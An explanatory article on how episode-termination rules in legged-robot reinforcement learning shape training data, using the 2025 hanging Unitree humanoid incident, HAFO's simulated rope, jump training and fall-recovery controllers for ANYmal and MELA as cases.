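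Some tasks penalize a fall in addition to ending the episode, which already deprives the robot of future reward. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces Isaac Lab's reward settings for the Unitree H1, a human-sized humanoid. Termination subtracts 200 points, while the robot can earn at most 1 point per step for matching its commanded speed and 1 for matching its turning rate. At 50 steps per second, the penalty equals the reward for 2 seconds of perfect walking. With the usual discount of 0.99, a perfect walker also loses about 200 points of future reward when it falls, so the penalty roughly doubles the loss. A robot early in training has little future reward to lose, so the penalty is most of what it loses by falling.

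### Starting in any orientation

Isaac Lab includes a function that starts a robot in a random orientation, with every rotation equally likely. Unitree's quadruped settings use the ordinary reset function instead.

Switching to the random function would achieve very little on its own, because the tilt limit would still end most episodes almost immediately. If every orientation is equally likely, the share of starts tilted by more than an angle θ is

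(1 + cos θ) / 2

Eighty-five percent of episodes would start beyond Unitree's limit of 0.8 radians, 77 percent beyond the 1-radian limit in mjlab's example, and 55 percent beyond LeggedGym-Ex's limit of about 84 degrees.

Under Unitree's settings, each episode that started beyond the limit would end after one step. If all the others lasted the full 1,000 steps, the one-step episodes would make up 85 percent of episodes but only about 0.6 percent of the data. That data would also teach the policy almost nothing about getting up, because the critic's target would include no future reward, and a useful push with one leg would therefore look hardly any better than a useless movement.

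A grace period at the start of an episode is one way around this. In Jiminy, an open-source robot simulator, the termination functions documented in *Locomotion* can keep an episode going for a chosen time whatever happens, though the default is zero. With a 5-second grace period, a robot that started on its back would have 5 seconds to stand up before the tilt rule applied. The rule would then apply for the rest of the episode, so the robot would get no practice at getting up from a fall in the middle of a walk. Jiminy can also apply a rule in training and ignore it in tests, as Peng and colleagues did when they scored their policies in *DeepMimic*.

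Isaac Lab's standard termination functions have no grace period, so a designer who wants one has to write it. The designer also has to start the robot high enough that no limb is inside the floor, and allow time for it to land.

### Which rules end the episode for an inverted, pinned or lifted robot

The next table applies the standard rules in Isaac Lab and mjlab, plus two less common ones, to three cases: a robot lying on its back, a robot pinned under an object with its torso still level, and a robot held upright with its feet off the ground. The entries come from reading how each rule works, not from running it.

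| Rule | Inverted | Pinned, torso level | Lifted, torso upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact on the base | Yes | If the object or floor touches the base | No |
| Tilt limit | Yes | No | No |
| Minimum height | Usually, on flat ground | If the object presses the robot low enough | No |
| Joint angle limit | Only if a joint nears the end of its range | Only if a joint nears the end of its range | Only if a joint nears the end of its range |
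| Joint speed limit | Only if the legs thrash | Unlikely | Only if the legs thrash |
| Motor torque limit | Possibly | Likely if the robot pushes hard | Unlikely |
| Invalid numbers in the simulation | Unlikely | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Jiminy's flying rule | If only the feet have contact points | No, if a foot is on the ground | Yes |
| Eight seconds without a new foothold | Other rules act first | If the feet cannot reach their targets | Usually |

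The time-out applies in all three situations and doesn't count as a failure. Isaac Lab also has a version of the time-out that ends the episode after a set number of commands rather than seconds.

#### Inverted

Several rules can end an episode when the robot is upside down, so removing one may change nothing. If Unitree's quadruped code had no contact rule, the tilt limit would still end the episode at 46 degrees, usually before the trunk reached the ground. Collecting data on fallen robots would require relaxing both rules.

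The height rule is less dependable because Isaac Lab measures height from a fixed zero level, not from the ground under the robot. According to a warning in the source code, this works only on flat terrain. With a limit of 0.2 metres, the rule would not end the episode if the robot were lying on its back on a platform 0.3 metres high.

Slopes also reduce how far a robot can tip downhill before the episode ends. With a 46-degree tilt limit, a quadruped standing parallel to a 25-degree slope, the steepest in Rudin's training terrain, can tip only another 21 degrees. The policy therefore gets less practice at recovering from stumbles on hillsides than on flat ground.

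#### Pinned

The contact rule usually catches a robot with an object on its back, but an object lying across the legs may not touch the base. Isaac Lab also checks the net contact force on each body part, so equal pushes from opposite sides cancel out. If a robot were wedged between two walls with its weight on its feet, the net force on its trunk could be close to zero. In practice, a robot walking between the walls would probably brush one first and trigger the rule.

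The torque rule compares the torque the controller requested with the torque the motor delivered. A difference means the motor has reached its limit. A robot straining against a weight it cannot move might trigger this rule, which would cut off its attempts to push free. Neither of the two guides to Unitree's settings includes the rule.

mjlab can also end an episode when the simulator produces infinite or undefined numbers. This is a safeguard against errors and has nothing to do with falling. It could still affect a pinned robot, because a body squeezed hard between two others is a difficult case for many physics simulators. Zakka and colleagues save the last few states before such an error so that users can replay them, which would help a designer see whether the robot had been trapped.

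#### Lifted

None of the ordinary rules responds when something raises a robot straight up. Its base touches nothing, its torso is level, and its height is well above the minimum. If a simulated robot were hanging from a rope, it could stay there for a full 20-second episode and supply 1,000 samples, provided it didn't swing past the tilt limit. The data contain no such samples because nothing in a standard walking task lifts the robot, so loosening the terminations would not help. (Isaac Lab has a function that applies random forces to a robot's body parts, but a random force does not hold a robot at a fixed height.)

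Jiminy's flying rule is an exception. It ends the episode when the robot's lowest contact point is more than a set distance above the ground. According to the documentation, the rule is meant to discourage jumps, which can frighten people nearby, damage the robot and transfer poorly from simulation to reality. It would end the episode just as quickly if a rope held the robot above that height, so a designer who added a rope would have to remove the rule. It does not trigger if the robot's toes still brush the floor.

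The flying rule might also apply to an inverted robot, because the rule checks only the points that the designer has defined as possible contacts. If those are all on the feet, a robot lying on its back with its legs in the air counts as flying.

In *GeCCo*, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained ANYmal to place its feet on a sequence of targets and ended an episode if the robot spent 8 seconds without completing the current stage. For walking targets, a foot must be touching the ground within 10 centimetres of the right spot. A hanging robot cannot do this, and a trapped robot might fail too. But some episodes have targets in the air, which a hanging robot might still touch with a foot. Unlike a contact rule, this rule would leave up to 8 seconds of data on the robot's attempts to continue.

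### Why designers still end episodes on contact

Atanassov and colleagues say that the contact rule makes the policy safe to deploy and easier to train. The safety argument is convincing before a fall, because a policy that loses all future reward when the robot's body touches the ground has a strong incentive to avoid that contact. But the rule also leaves the policy untrained for what happens after a fall, so its joint commands may then be unsafe for the robot or anyone near it.

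In *Learning to Walk With Less*, Affonso, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026) used Isaac Lab's standard walking tasks for four quadrupeds. They explain that ending an episode on contact penalizes instability and stops the policy from exploiting odd or non-upright ways of moving. Their reward favors matching the commanded speed with a level body, which a quadruped could do while sliding on its belly. The contact rule prevents this without a separate reward for body height. Atanassov and colleagues do include such a reward, centred on 0.6 metres, so belly-sliding would already be a poor strategy for their robot.

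Affonso and colleagues describe the rule as covering the base and every other part except the feet. But the paper's ANYmal reward settings include a per-step penalty for non-foot contacts. If the first such contact always ended the episode, the penalty could apply only once. So some contacts may end the episode while others only reduce the reward, as in the 2021 recipe.

The Jiminy documentation repeats the argument from *DeepMimic* that useless samples clutter the training data. It adds that ending the episode assumes the robot can no longer recover, and helps if the condition is "on point". Designers can check this assumption for a particular robot and limit. A stiff humanoid with weak ankles may be unable to recover from a 46-degree tilt, while a quadruped that can throw out a leg may do so routinely. The G1 guide tells users to raise the tilt limit if they want the robot to recover from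 larger tilts.

Ending episodes on contact can also cause problems for methods that build on this setup. To save simulation time, Affonso and colleagues trained a second neural network to predict the robot's next state and reward, then used its predictions in place of the last 4 of every 16 simulated steps. The network does not predict whether the episode would have ended, and they warn that in tasks with frequent early terminations, the predicted steps may be physically impossible. They expected this to matter little for their own robots, which walked on flat ground. A predictor trained only on steps before a fall has no examples of how a robot moves afterwards, so it could not supply the missing data on getting up.

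### Delays and probabilities

LeggedGym-Ex keeps the termination rule but delays it, resetting a robot only after 0.1 seconds in a failed state (5 steps at 50 steps per second). A brief knock on the trunk may therefore not end the episode, and the policy can learn to correct it, but 0.1 seconds is too short for the robot to get up from the ground.

LeggedGym-Ex also includes settings for a method called Constraints as Termination, or CaT. In this approach, breaking a limit does not necessarily end the episode but gives it some probability of ending, which rises with the size of the violation. A simple version of the formula is

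δ = p × min(violation / scale, 1)

where δ is the probability that the episode ends at this step, p is the highest probability the designer allows, and "scale" is the violation at which δ reaches that maximum. A joint that slightly exceeds its torque limit then costs the policy a little expected reward, while a large excess costs much more. The critic's target becomes

target = reward + 0.99 × (1 − δ) × predicted value of the next state

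An ordinary step has δ = 0 and a hard termination has δ = 1, so the formula covers everything between them.

A designer could treat trunk contact this way, but even a small termination probability adds up. Suppose each step on the ground ends the episode with probability δ = 0.05. At 50 steps per second, the robot has about an 8 percent chance of lasting 1 second and a 0.6 percent chance of lasting 2. If getting up takes 2 seconds, the data will contain many attempts but hardly any that finish. With δ at 0.01, about 37 percent of attempts would last the full 2 seconds.

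The program can also leave the robot where it is and multiply future rewards by (1 − δ). The expected reward is the same as with random endings, but the data differ because the robot stays on the ground until it gets up or time runs out. The data will include complete recoveries if the policy ever finds a way to get up, but early training can fill up with useless struggling, which early termination was meant to prevent.

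But keeping the robot in the simulation does little to encourage it to stand up. With an ordinary discount of 0.99, a reward 2 seconds away counts for 37 percent of its full value, but for only about 0.2 percent if δ is 0.05 throughout those 2 seconds.

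## Robots hung off the ground: the 2025 Unitree H1 incident and training on a simulated rope

The standard walking tasks contain nothing that could hold a simulated robot in the air, but operators routinely hang up real humanoids. In the hanging start described in Unitree's *G1 User Manual*, the operator ties a rope to the robot's shoulders, hoists it on a frame until its feet leave the floor, and switches it on. The operator then lowers the robot until its feet touch the floor before starting the walking controller. If the operator reverses these last two steps, the controller starts running while the robot is still hanging.

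### The July 2025 video

On July 19, 2025, Cix Liv, who runs a robot-combat company called REK in San Francisco, posted a video of a humanoid hanging from a crane. The robot starts flailing its arms and legs and brings the crane down close to the people beside it. Liv blamed human error. In a follow-up post quoted by Futurism, he wrote that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". The robot could still walk afterwards.

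OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is dated July 21, two days after Liv's post. News reports disagree about other details. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, identified the robot as a Unitree H1, which is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms, while Futurism said it looked like the smaller G1. Fox News placed the scene in a Chinese factory, probably by confusing it with a May 2025 clip of another H1 flailing beside two workers. Ngo added that nobody had independently verified the July video and that some viewers suspected a publicity stunt.

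Liv's first-hand explanation describes the circumstances but not the mechanism. The public doesn't know which policy REK ran, who trained it, what poses its training episodes started from or what ended them. REK also hasn't published the motor settings or sensor logs. "Full body" indicates only that the policy controlled the arms as well as the legs.

Later accounts add little. Liv discussed the incident with the journalist Ashlee Vance for *Inside San Francisco's Robot Fight Club* (2025). Futurism's summary of the interview (2025) says the robot could not rely on its usual means of staying stable. eWeek's *Robot Fight Club Powered By VR Will 'Be The Next UFC'* (2025) says the robot lost its "stability sensors", which would be a hardware fault. eWeek drew on the same interview, so this is more likely a loose paraphrase than a separate finding.

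### Missing training states and other explanations

If the policy had never been trained with the robot hanging, its joint commands in the air were extrapolated from standing and walking. That would explain the thrashing, but several other faults would too.

One possible cause is a wrong start-up procedure. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree H1 User Manual*, written by a German distributor, tells the operator to lower the H1 until its feet touch the ground before switching on the walking mode. Similarly, Fourier's *Deploy to Real Robot* tells the user to lower the rope until the robot stands, and only then hand control to the learned walking policy. AgiBot's *Startup Guide* requires both feet to be fully on the ground before the robot starts balancing. By Liv's account, REK skipped this step. That would explain why the robot was hanging with a policy running, but not why the policy then behaved badly.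 States missing from its training could still explain that.

A different start-up mistake could instead explain the movements. The H1's built-in motion program starts when the robot is switched on and keeps sending commands even if nobody touches the remote control. MYBOTSHOP's manual warns that the robot can jitter if users run their own software without first turning this program off, because both programs then command the same motors. This could happen with any policy, however broad its training. The manual mentions jitter, though, while the video shows full swings of the arms and legs.

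State-estimation error is another possible cause. Many walking policies take the body's velocity as an input, but a real robot has no sensor that measures it directly. Engineers commonly estimate it from the motion of the legs by assuming that the foot carrying the weight stays still on the floor. When both feet dangle, that assumption fails, and a leg swinging backward can register as the body moving forward. The policy would then be correcting for a speed the robot doesn't have. Training in a simulator that supplies the true velocity would not prevent this, even if the episodes included hanging.

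The May clip is a reason to be cautious about simple explanations. According to Boing Boing (2025), one of the workers pulled the crane back, and the robot stopped moving once it hung in the air. If hanging were enough to cause thrashing, the thrashing should have got worse at that point. However, someone may have switched the motors off just then, or the robot may have been running a different program. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* suggested that the tether on the robot's head had disturbed its balance, or that a program had not run as expected, but Unitree had confirmed neither.

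Four years before the H1 incident, Unitree's *GO1 User Manual* (2021) warned owners not to lift that small quadruped in its "sport mode" because it might move unpredictably and hurt someone. The manual doesn't specify whether sport mode is a learned policy. If engineers wrote the controller by hand, the warning suggests that the problem extends to any controller that assumes the robot is on the ground.

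### How hanging can resemble falling

A walking policy often has no sensor in the soles of the robot's feet. For example, the inputs to the humanoid controller in *HAFO* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) are the body's rotation speed, the direction of gravity, the joint angles and speeds, the policy's previous output and the user's commands. None of these directly indicates whether the robot is standing on anything. This hardly matters in ordinary training, because the robot is nearly always standing on something.

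When someone lifts such a robot while an ordinary walking policy is running, the load on the joints changes first. A PD controller produces torque only when a joint is away from its target, so to support the body on a bent knee, the policy has to command a straighter knee angle than the actual one. With illustrative values of 150 newton-metres per radian for the controller's stiffness and 30 newton-metres for the torque the knee needs, the target has to be 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees, straighter than the joint. Once the robot is off the floor, the same command makes the leg kick out by nearly that amount.

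When the hanging robot kicks, its torso rotates the opposite way. On the ground, friction under the feet would absorb the reaction, but a rope resists it only weakly. The robot's sensors register the rotation and tilt. In training, a sudden tilt nearly always came from a push or a stumble, and the robot earned reward by reacting quickly, for example by pressing down with its ankle or stepping in the direction of the fall.

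Neither action works in the air, because the ankle has nothing to press on and the stepping foot never lands. If the torso tips forward, the policy swings a leg forward to take a step, which tips the torso further forward, much as a diver who lifts the legs in mid-air folds at the waist. As the tilt grows, the policy commands a larger step.

The inputs then move further from anything in the training data. Joint speeds are unusual because unloaded legs move faster than loaded ones, and the policy's next observation includes its previous output, which is now unusual too. In simulation, a tilt limit would soon reset the robot. A real robot keeps receiving new commands many times a second until someone intervenes. On the H1, this means pressing two buttons that switch the motors to passive damping.

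This sequence is a plausible reconstruction, but it may not be what happened to REK's robot. The motion also might die out rather than keep growing, leaving the robot hanging still, if the policy responds only mildly to tilt or if the joints and rope absorb enough energy.

Even without foot sensors, a policy could in principle use its previous output and the joint angles to detect that the robot is hanging. In the example above, the knee stays 0.2 radians short of its target when the robot stands and almost reaches the target when it hangs. But training doesn't reward a network for learning this distinction if every episode takes place on the ground.

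### HAFO's simulated rope

Dong and colleagues wanted a humanoid that could work while carrying loads, being shoved or hanging from a rope, for example to clean the outside of a tall building. They trained a controller for the Unitree G1 in a simulation that included the pull of a rope.

Real cables are hard to simulate because they swing, twist and go slack, so *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) used only real hardware to teach a humanoid on cables to swing itself up. A robot arm acted as the teacher, amplifying or damping the swing in time with the humanoid's motion. The first stage of training collected 50,000 steps, about half of what Rudin and colleagues' simulated robots collected for a single network update. The paper then used those data to pre-train a critic before training a new policy.

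HAFO instead leaves out the cable and simulates only its effect on the robot, as a spring with a damper:

m·a = Kp·(x_des − x) + Kd·(v_des − v) + f_ext

Here m is the robot's mass and a is its acceleration. The spring pulls the pelvis from its current position x toward a chosen point x_des, with stiffness Kp. The damper, with strength Kd, resists any difference between the pelvis's velocity v and that point's velocity v_des. The last term, f_ext, is the external force, which for a hanging robot includes gravity and any push from the floor. Moving x_des upward acts like a crane winding in its cable. In a comparison by Dong and colleagues, a spring without the damper made the robot oscillate noticeably.

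The formula only approximates a rope. As written, it would push the pelvis down if the robot rose above x_des, which a rope cannot do. If the damper also acts sideways, the simulated robot swings less than a real one would.

#### How far the spring has to stretch

A G1 weighs about 35 kilograms, so gravity pulls on it with 35 × 9.81 = 343 newtons. When the robot hangs at rest, its acceleration and velocity are zero, and the spring alone balances its weight:

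Kp × extension = 343 newtons

Dong and colleagues don't publish the spring's stiffness. At an illustrative 2,000 newtons per metre, the spring extends by 343 / 2,000 = 0.172 metres. The table shows what happens as the target rises, assuming the robot keeps its pelvis at standing height until the spring lifts it.

| Height of the target above the standing pelvis | Pull of the spring | Weight left on the feet | Result |
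|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 N | 343 N | Ordinary standing |
| 5 cm | 100 N | 243 N | The feet carry 71 percent of the weight |
| 10 cm | 200 N | 143 N | The feet carry 42 percent |
| 17.2 cm | 343 N | 0 N | The feet are about to leave the floor |
| 27.2 cm | 343 N | 0 N | The robot hangs 10 cm up |

Halving the stiffness would double the extension to 34 centimetres. Without a damper, a robot hanging from the 2,000 N/m spring would bob about 1.2 times a second.

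The middle rows matter as much as the last because every robot that starts on a rope passes through a stage where its feet touch the floor but carry only part of its weight. A spring with a moving target produces the whole range of loads on the feet, whereas placing the robot in mid-air at a reset would not.

#### Increasing the pull and releasing it

The force curriculum starts with a light pull and increases it gradually as the policy trains. Dong and colleagues also randomize where on the body the force acts, the timing of its cycle, and when it drops out. The attachment point matters because the G1's manual has users hang the robot by its shoulders, well above the pelvis. A robot hung from above its centre of mass tends to swing back upright, while one held close to its centre of mass tips over more easily. Dropping the force at random times gives the policy practice at landing. A robot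 released from 10 centimetres has about 0.14 seconds before its feet hit the floor.

In this setup, the rope can lift the robot off the ground mid-episode, so HAFO doesn't need to start episodes with the robot hanging to produce the missing states. Standard termination rules wouldn't end the episode either, because lifting an upright robot doesn't trigger them.

#### One policy for the legs and one for the arms

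HAFO divides the G1's 29 joints between two policies. One controls the 15 joints of the legs and waist and follows commands for walking speed, turning rate and standing still. The other controls the 14 arm joints and follows recorded human movements. PPO trains the two together, each with its own reward and critic. The arm movements keep disturbing the robot's balance, which trains the leg policy to compensate.

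When two policies disturb each other as they learn, each can ruin the other's training. Dong and colleagues therefore let the arm policy add only a bounded correction to the recorded joint angles. They also start with reduced versions of the recorded movements and work up to the full range. To prepare the robot to carry loads, they apply random forces to its hands.

The critics receive the rope's force and the body's true velocity as inputs, but neither policy receives the force. A critic's value estimates can therefore account for the robot hanging from the start, while the policy has to infer this from the robot's joints and orientation at a single instant. The listed observation of 111 numbers contains no history beyond the previous output.

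#### What the reward asks of a hanging robot

The leg policy's reward depends on whether the rope's spring is pulling. When the spring exerts no force, the policy is rewarded for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, and penalized if the body is at the wrong height or rocks too fast. When the spring pulls, all of those terms switch off. The policy is instead rewarded for keeping the robot's legs near their default pose, with extra penalties on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration and changes in output.

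Dong and colleagues write that the robot switches between walking and hanging behavior spontaneously, without any predefined switching logic. This is true of the finished policy, but the training reward contains an explicit switch. It rewards the policy for walking as commanded when nothing pulls on the robot and for keeping still when something does.

This solves a problem that adding the rope alone would not. A hanging robot cannot walk at a commanded speed or lower itself to the correct height. Under the ordinary reward, the policy would collect plenty of data in the air but find few actions there that improved its score. It might even learn to pedal its legs, because swinging them could briefly move the body in the commanded direction.

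### The suspension test

Dong and colleagues trained HAFO in the Isaac Gym simulator and tested it in MuJoCo, another simulator, where a policy that relied on quirks of Isaac Gym would probably have failed. In the suspension test, a rope lifted the robot and set it down again while its arms followed reference movements. The researchers compared HAFO with two versions of it that each lacked one component, and with two baselines in which a learned policy controlled only the lower body. One baseline played back the arm movements without feedback, and the other held the upper body fixed.

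The action-change score measures how abruptly the motion commands change, and the arm error is the average difference between the intended and actual joint angles. Lower is better for both. The values come from the paper's table because its text swaps HAFO's two scores.

| Controller | Action change | Arm error (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| HAFO | 0.38 ± 0.16 | 0.20 ± 0.04 |
| HAFO without force training | 4.52 ± 1.77 | 1.16 ± 0.66 |
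| HAFO without the arm policy | 1.60 ± 0.49 | 0.27 ± 0.24 |
| Baseline with arms played back | 2.49 ± 2.38 | 0.27 ± 0.11 |
| Baseline with fixed upper body | 5.66 ± 4.50 | 0.29 ± 0.15 |

Without force training, HAFO's commands changed about 12 times as much, and the arms were off by an average of 1.16 radians (66 degrees). Dong and colleagues attribute similar behavior in a baseline to the rope's swing, which triggers emergency corrections suited to a robot losing its balance. The mechanism described above would produce the same result, although the paper doesn't test the explanation separately.

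Two of the explanations for the REK video don't apply to the abrupt commands from the version of HAFO without force training. Its policy doesn't take the body's velocity as an input, so an error in estimating velocity cannot have caused them, and no second program was competing for control of the motors. A gap in training can therefore be enough to make a hanging humanoid's commands erratic, though this doesn't prove that it was the cause at REK.

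The arm errors are relevant to Liv's remark about a "full body policy". The two baselines, which did not use a learned policy for the arms, kept their arm error below 0.3 radians even while their leg commands jumped around. HAFO without force training did use one, and its arm error was about four times as large. When every joint is under some learned policy, any joint can respond badly to an unfamiliar situation.

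#### What the ablation leaves open

The ablation removed the whole force module, not just the rope, so the version without force training also had no practice with forces on its hands. It presumably never earned the rewards for keeping still in the air either, because those apply only while the spring pulls. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap between 4.52 and 0.38.

The hand forces probably account for some of it, since force training also helped on the ground. Under the largest test force, 50 newtons on each hand, HAFO's arm error was 0.46 radians with force training and 1.36 without it. A robot trained to withstand hard pulls on its hands may also handle a pull on its body better, even if it has never hung from anything.

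Another comparison in the table makes the benefit of force training look smaller. HAFO without the arm policy and the first baseline both played back their arm movements, but only HAFO had force training. Its action-change score was 1.60, compared with 2.49 for the baseline, whose scores varied so widely that the ranges overlap. The two systems differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test either. It does suggest that force training has its full effect only when the policy can react with the whole body.

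Two further experiments would settle most of this: one that keeps the forces on the hands and removes only the rope, and one that keeps the rope but uses the ordinary walking reward while the robot hangs. If the first policy thrashed and the second stayed calm, states missing from training would be the main cause. If both thrashed, the reward for keeping still would matter at least as much as the states. The existing results support the coverage explanation but don't separate it from the effect of the reward.

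### Trials on a real G1

Dong and colleagues then ran HAFO on a real G1. In the first suspension trial, they started the policy while the robot was already hanging, as REK says it did. The action-change score was 0.19 and the arm error was 0.13 radians. Both were better than in the simulated test, probably because simply hanging is easier to handle than moving up and down.

The second trial imitated work on a high building. A rope lifted the robot off the ground, an operator controlled it remotely as it worked in the air, and the rope then set it down on its feet. The scores were 0.43 and 0.21, close to those from simulation. According to Dong and colleagues, HAFO completed this trial and the existing method they compared it with did not. They don't give scores for the failed runs or the number of attempts, so the trials show that a suspended start can work on this robot but not how reliably.

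They also lifted the G1 onto a raised platform, where it started walking again. They adapted the method to the Unitree H1-2, a 70-kilogram relative of the H1, but only in simulation, so nobody has shown that training on a simulated rope would have kept a real H1 from thrashing.

A policy that can start in the air makes start-up easier, because the operator no longer has to time the handover to when the feet take the weight. It still doesn't cover everything that can happen to a lifted robot. HAFO's orientation penalties stay on at all times, so the policy learns to hang upright. A G1 hanging by one ankle or wedged against the frame would be in a different state. The wedged case is closer to the problem of robots trapped by obstacles.

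### Starting episodes in mid-jump

Jumping robots also spend time with their feet off the ground, and some designers start training episodes in midair. Olsen, Pettersen and Alexis (2025), in *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning*, trained Jumper, a 14.5-kilogram quadruped, to leap to a chosen height or distance. They borrowed reference state initialization from systems like *DeepMimic* but had no recorded jump to copy, so they used the physics of thrown objects instead.

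Once a robot leaves the ground, its centre of mass follows a parabola that depends only on its speed and direction at takeoff. Olsen and colleagues calculated the parabola for the jump they wanted, picked positions and velocities along it, and combined them with random joint angles that the robot's legs can reach. Each episode started in one of four stages: standing or squatting, in flight, just before touchdown, or landed near the goal. For long jumps, episodes that started just before touchdown had the paws slightly forward, which helped the policy learn to brace.

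Early in training, the standing starts favored deep squats, from which a jump is easy to discover. They widened to all reasonable standing poses as the policy improved. With these starts, the policy learned without the reward for squatting that an earlier method had added.

Strict termination rules kept the data focused on jumping. An episode ended if the robot didn't jump within a time limit, moved too far from its starting point without jumping, hit anything, or slowed down too sharply on landing. It also ended if the jump fell short of a set standard, or was predicted to based on the parabola. The training data therefore included flight and landing from the resets, but not what happens after a bad landing, because the episode had already ended.

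On the real robot, the longest jump covered 1.25 metres and landed within 4 millimetres of the target, and the highest reached 1.01 metres. Olsen and colleagues say their starting states cover all reasonable configurations, but acknowledge that a first jump from a slippery surface can leave the robot out of its normal stance and make a second jump more likely to fail. They address this by switching to the separate walking policy, which can bring the robot back to that stance.

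#### Flight and suspension

Jumper's training contains many states with all four feet off the ground, but only in free flight. If the body is 0.45 metres high when the feet leave the ground and peaks at 1 metre, the robot is in the air for roughly 0.7 seconds, or about 40 decisions at the policy's rate of 60 a second. The useful skill to learn in that time is preparing the legs for landing, but a robot hanging from a rope does not land.

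The forces also differ. In flight, gravity accelerates the body and legs equally, so the motors need almost no torque to hold a leg out. A rope holds the body up, so the motors must support the weight of an outstretched leg. The rope can also turn the body, whereas a robot in free flight can change the rotation it had at takeoff only by moving its limbs. An accelerometer reads about zero in free fall and full gravity on a rope. But Jumper's policy, like many others, receives only the direction of gravity, which is the same in both cases if the body is level.

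Jumper's policy has two other clues, its height and its velocity. If a rope held the robot still at a height of 1 metre, those inputs would match the top of a jump, which passes almost at once in training. The policy would probably hold the legs ready to land, which might be harmless, but it would have had no training in what to do if the robot stayed there for a minute.

The random forces in Jumper's jump training are at most 5 newtons along any axis, less than 4 percent of the robot's weight, so they are too weak to hold it up. But Olsen and colleagues caught the real robot in mid-air with a rope when they tested its highest jump, to spare its motors and gears.

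## Quadruped recovery controllers trained from fallen poses

A fallen robot is easier to simulate than a hanging one, and researchers were already training quadrupeds from fallen poses in 2019. Combining recovery with walking is harder. If the walking data stop at a fall and the recovery data start after one, the controller needs a way to determine when to switch policies, and the robot may then be in a state that neither policy was trained on. A 2019 controller for ANYmal and a 2020 system called MELA solved this in different ways.

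### Dropping ANYmal to create fallen poses

In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) dropped a simulated ANYmal from 1 metre in a random orientation, ran the simulation for 1.2 seconds so that it could land, and started the episode from the resulting state. They did this to keep limbs from starting inside the floor or each other. The trained policy righted the real robot from all nine poses they tried, including one that was almost upside down.

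They trained walking separately, in episodes that ended when the robot's base hit the ground or a joint passed its limit. They found that a single network trained in one session did not generalize across tasks, and suggested a hierarchy of networks instead.

*Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter, 2019) describes a hierarchical controller that splits recovery into three behaviors, each with its own network, starting states and ending conditions.

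| Behavior | Where episodes start | What ends them | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-righting | Dropped from 0.5 m with random joint angles | Time limit only | Torso upright, legs folded, all four feet on the ground |
| Standing up | Dropped in the same way, but nearly upright | Time limit only | Standing pose |
| Walking | Close to the standing pose | A fall or a joint-limit violation | Commanded speed and turning rate |

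Training episodes for self-righting and standing up do not end when the robot falls. The self-righting reward gives the most weight to getting the torso upright and penalizes hard impacts and jerky movements. Lee and colleagues kept the penalties on movement close to zero at first and raised them during training, because otherwise the policy learned to stop moving.

### A network that chooses the behavior

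A fourth network, the behavior selector, chooses between the other three 50 times a second. It receives all of their inputs, plus a record of which behavior ran last, and outputs a probability for each behavior.

Lee and colleagues trained the selector last, with the three behavior networks frozen. Each episode began in one of the starting states of a randomly chosen behavior and ended only at the time limit, so it continued even if the simulated robot fell while walking. The selector therefore collected data on what happens after a fall, both when the walking network keeps running and when self-righting takes over. The walking network still learned nothing about being on the floor, but the selector could learn not to use it there. In *DeepMimic*, by contrast, the choice between policies depended partly on critics that had never trained on a fallen character.

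Lee and colleagues first wrote the switching rules by hand, based mainly on torso tilt. They considered these rules robust enough for field use, but the transitions were often rough. In one failure, the robot started to stand up at a bad moment and fell, which a check on its joint angles would have prevented. They didn't measure the handwritten rules' success rate, because it would have depended on how many awkward cases they chose to test, so the evidence that the learned selector is better comes from examples.

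The selector also needed a reliable estimate of the body's height. ANYmal's standard estimator, which relied on planted feet, made large errors when the robot was lying down, so Lee and colleagues trained another network to estimate height from the body's orientation and the joint measurements. Without this network, the selector sometimes switched to walking while the real robot was on the floor, and in one case the robot jumped up and hit itself. The selector can choose the wrong policy even in a situation it has practised if the sensor readings misrepresent it.

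### Recovery on the real ANYmal

Lee and colleagues started the controller with the robot lying in 50 different positions, sometimes with its legs trapped under its body. The robot turned itself upright within 5 seconds every time. In another 50 tests, they disturbed the robot while it was standing or walking, for example by kicking it.

The controller failed to recover from three of more than 100 falls, a success rate of over 97 percent. With so few trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be from under 1 percent to about 8 percent. All the tests were on flat ground, and Lee and colleagues expected the controller to fail on steep slopes or rough terrain.

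They traced the failures to joint angles of a full turn or more. A leg at 370 degrees is in the same place as a leg at 10 degrees, so the fallen robot's pose was ordinary, but the network received a number so large that it had hardly ever appeared in training. Subtracting full turns from the reading would fix this without new training data.

### MELA: nine starting poses and eight blended networks

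In *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2020) blended several networks into a new one at every step to avoid switching abruptly between them. They tested this Multi-Expert Learning Architecture, or MELA, on Jueying, a 40-kilogram quadruped.

Training had two stages. In the first, they trained one policy to recover from falls and another to trot. Recovery episodes started from one of nine poses:

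- standing at normal height
- standing with straight knees
- standing or resting with the legs sprawled
- lying on the back
- lying on the left side
- lying on the right side
- crouching
- kneeling
- lying on the belly

Trotting episodes started from states in the manufacturer's gait for the robot, a form of reference state initialization. They ended if anything but a foot touched the ground, if the body tilted by more than 90 degrees, or if time ran out. The contact rule probably triggered most of the early terminations, since a quadruped tilted by 90 degrees on flat ground usually already has some part other than a foot touching the ground. Recovery episodes ended only when time ran out, because the robot had to pass through the states that ended trotting episodes to learn to leave them.

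In the second stage, Yang and colleagues made four copies of each policy, giving eight "experts", and added a gating network. Twenty-five times a second, the gating network outputs eight numbers, α₁ to α₈, that add up to 1. The system then calculates every connection weight W in the working network as

W = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + … + α₈W₈

where W₁ to W₈ are the corresponding weights in the experts. If one expert has a share of 0.9 and another 0.1, and their weights for a connection are 2.0 and −1.0, the working network uses 1.7.

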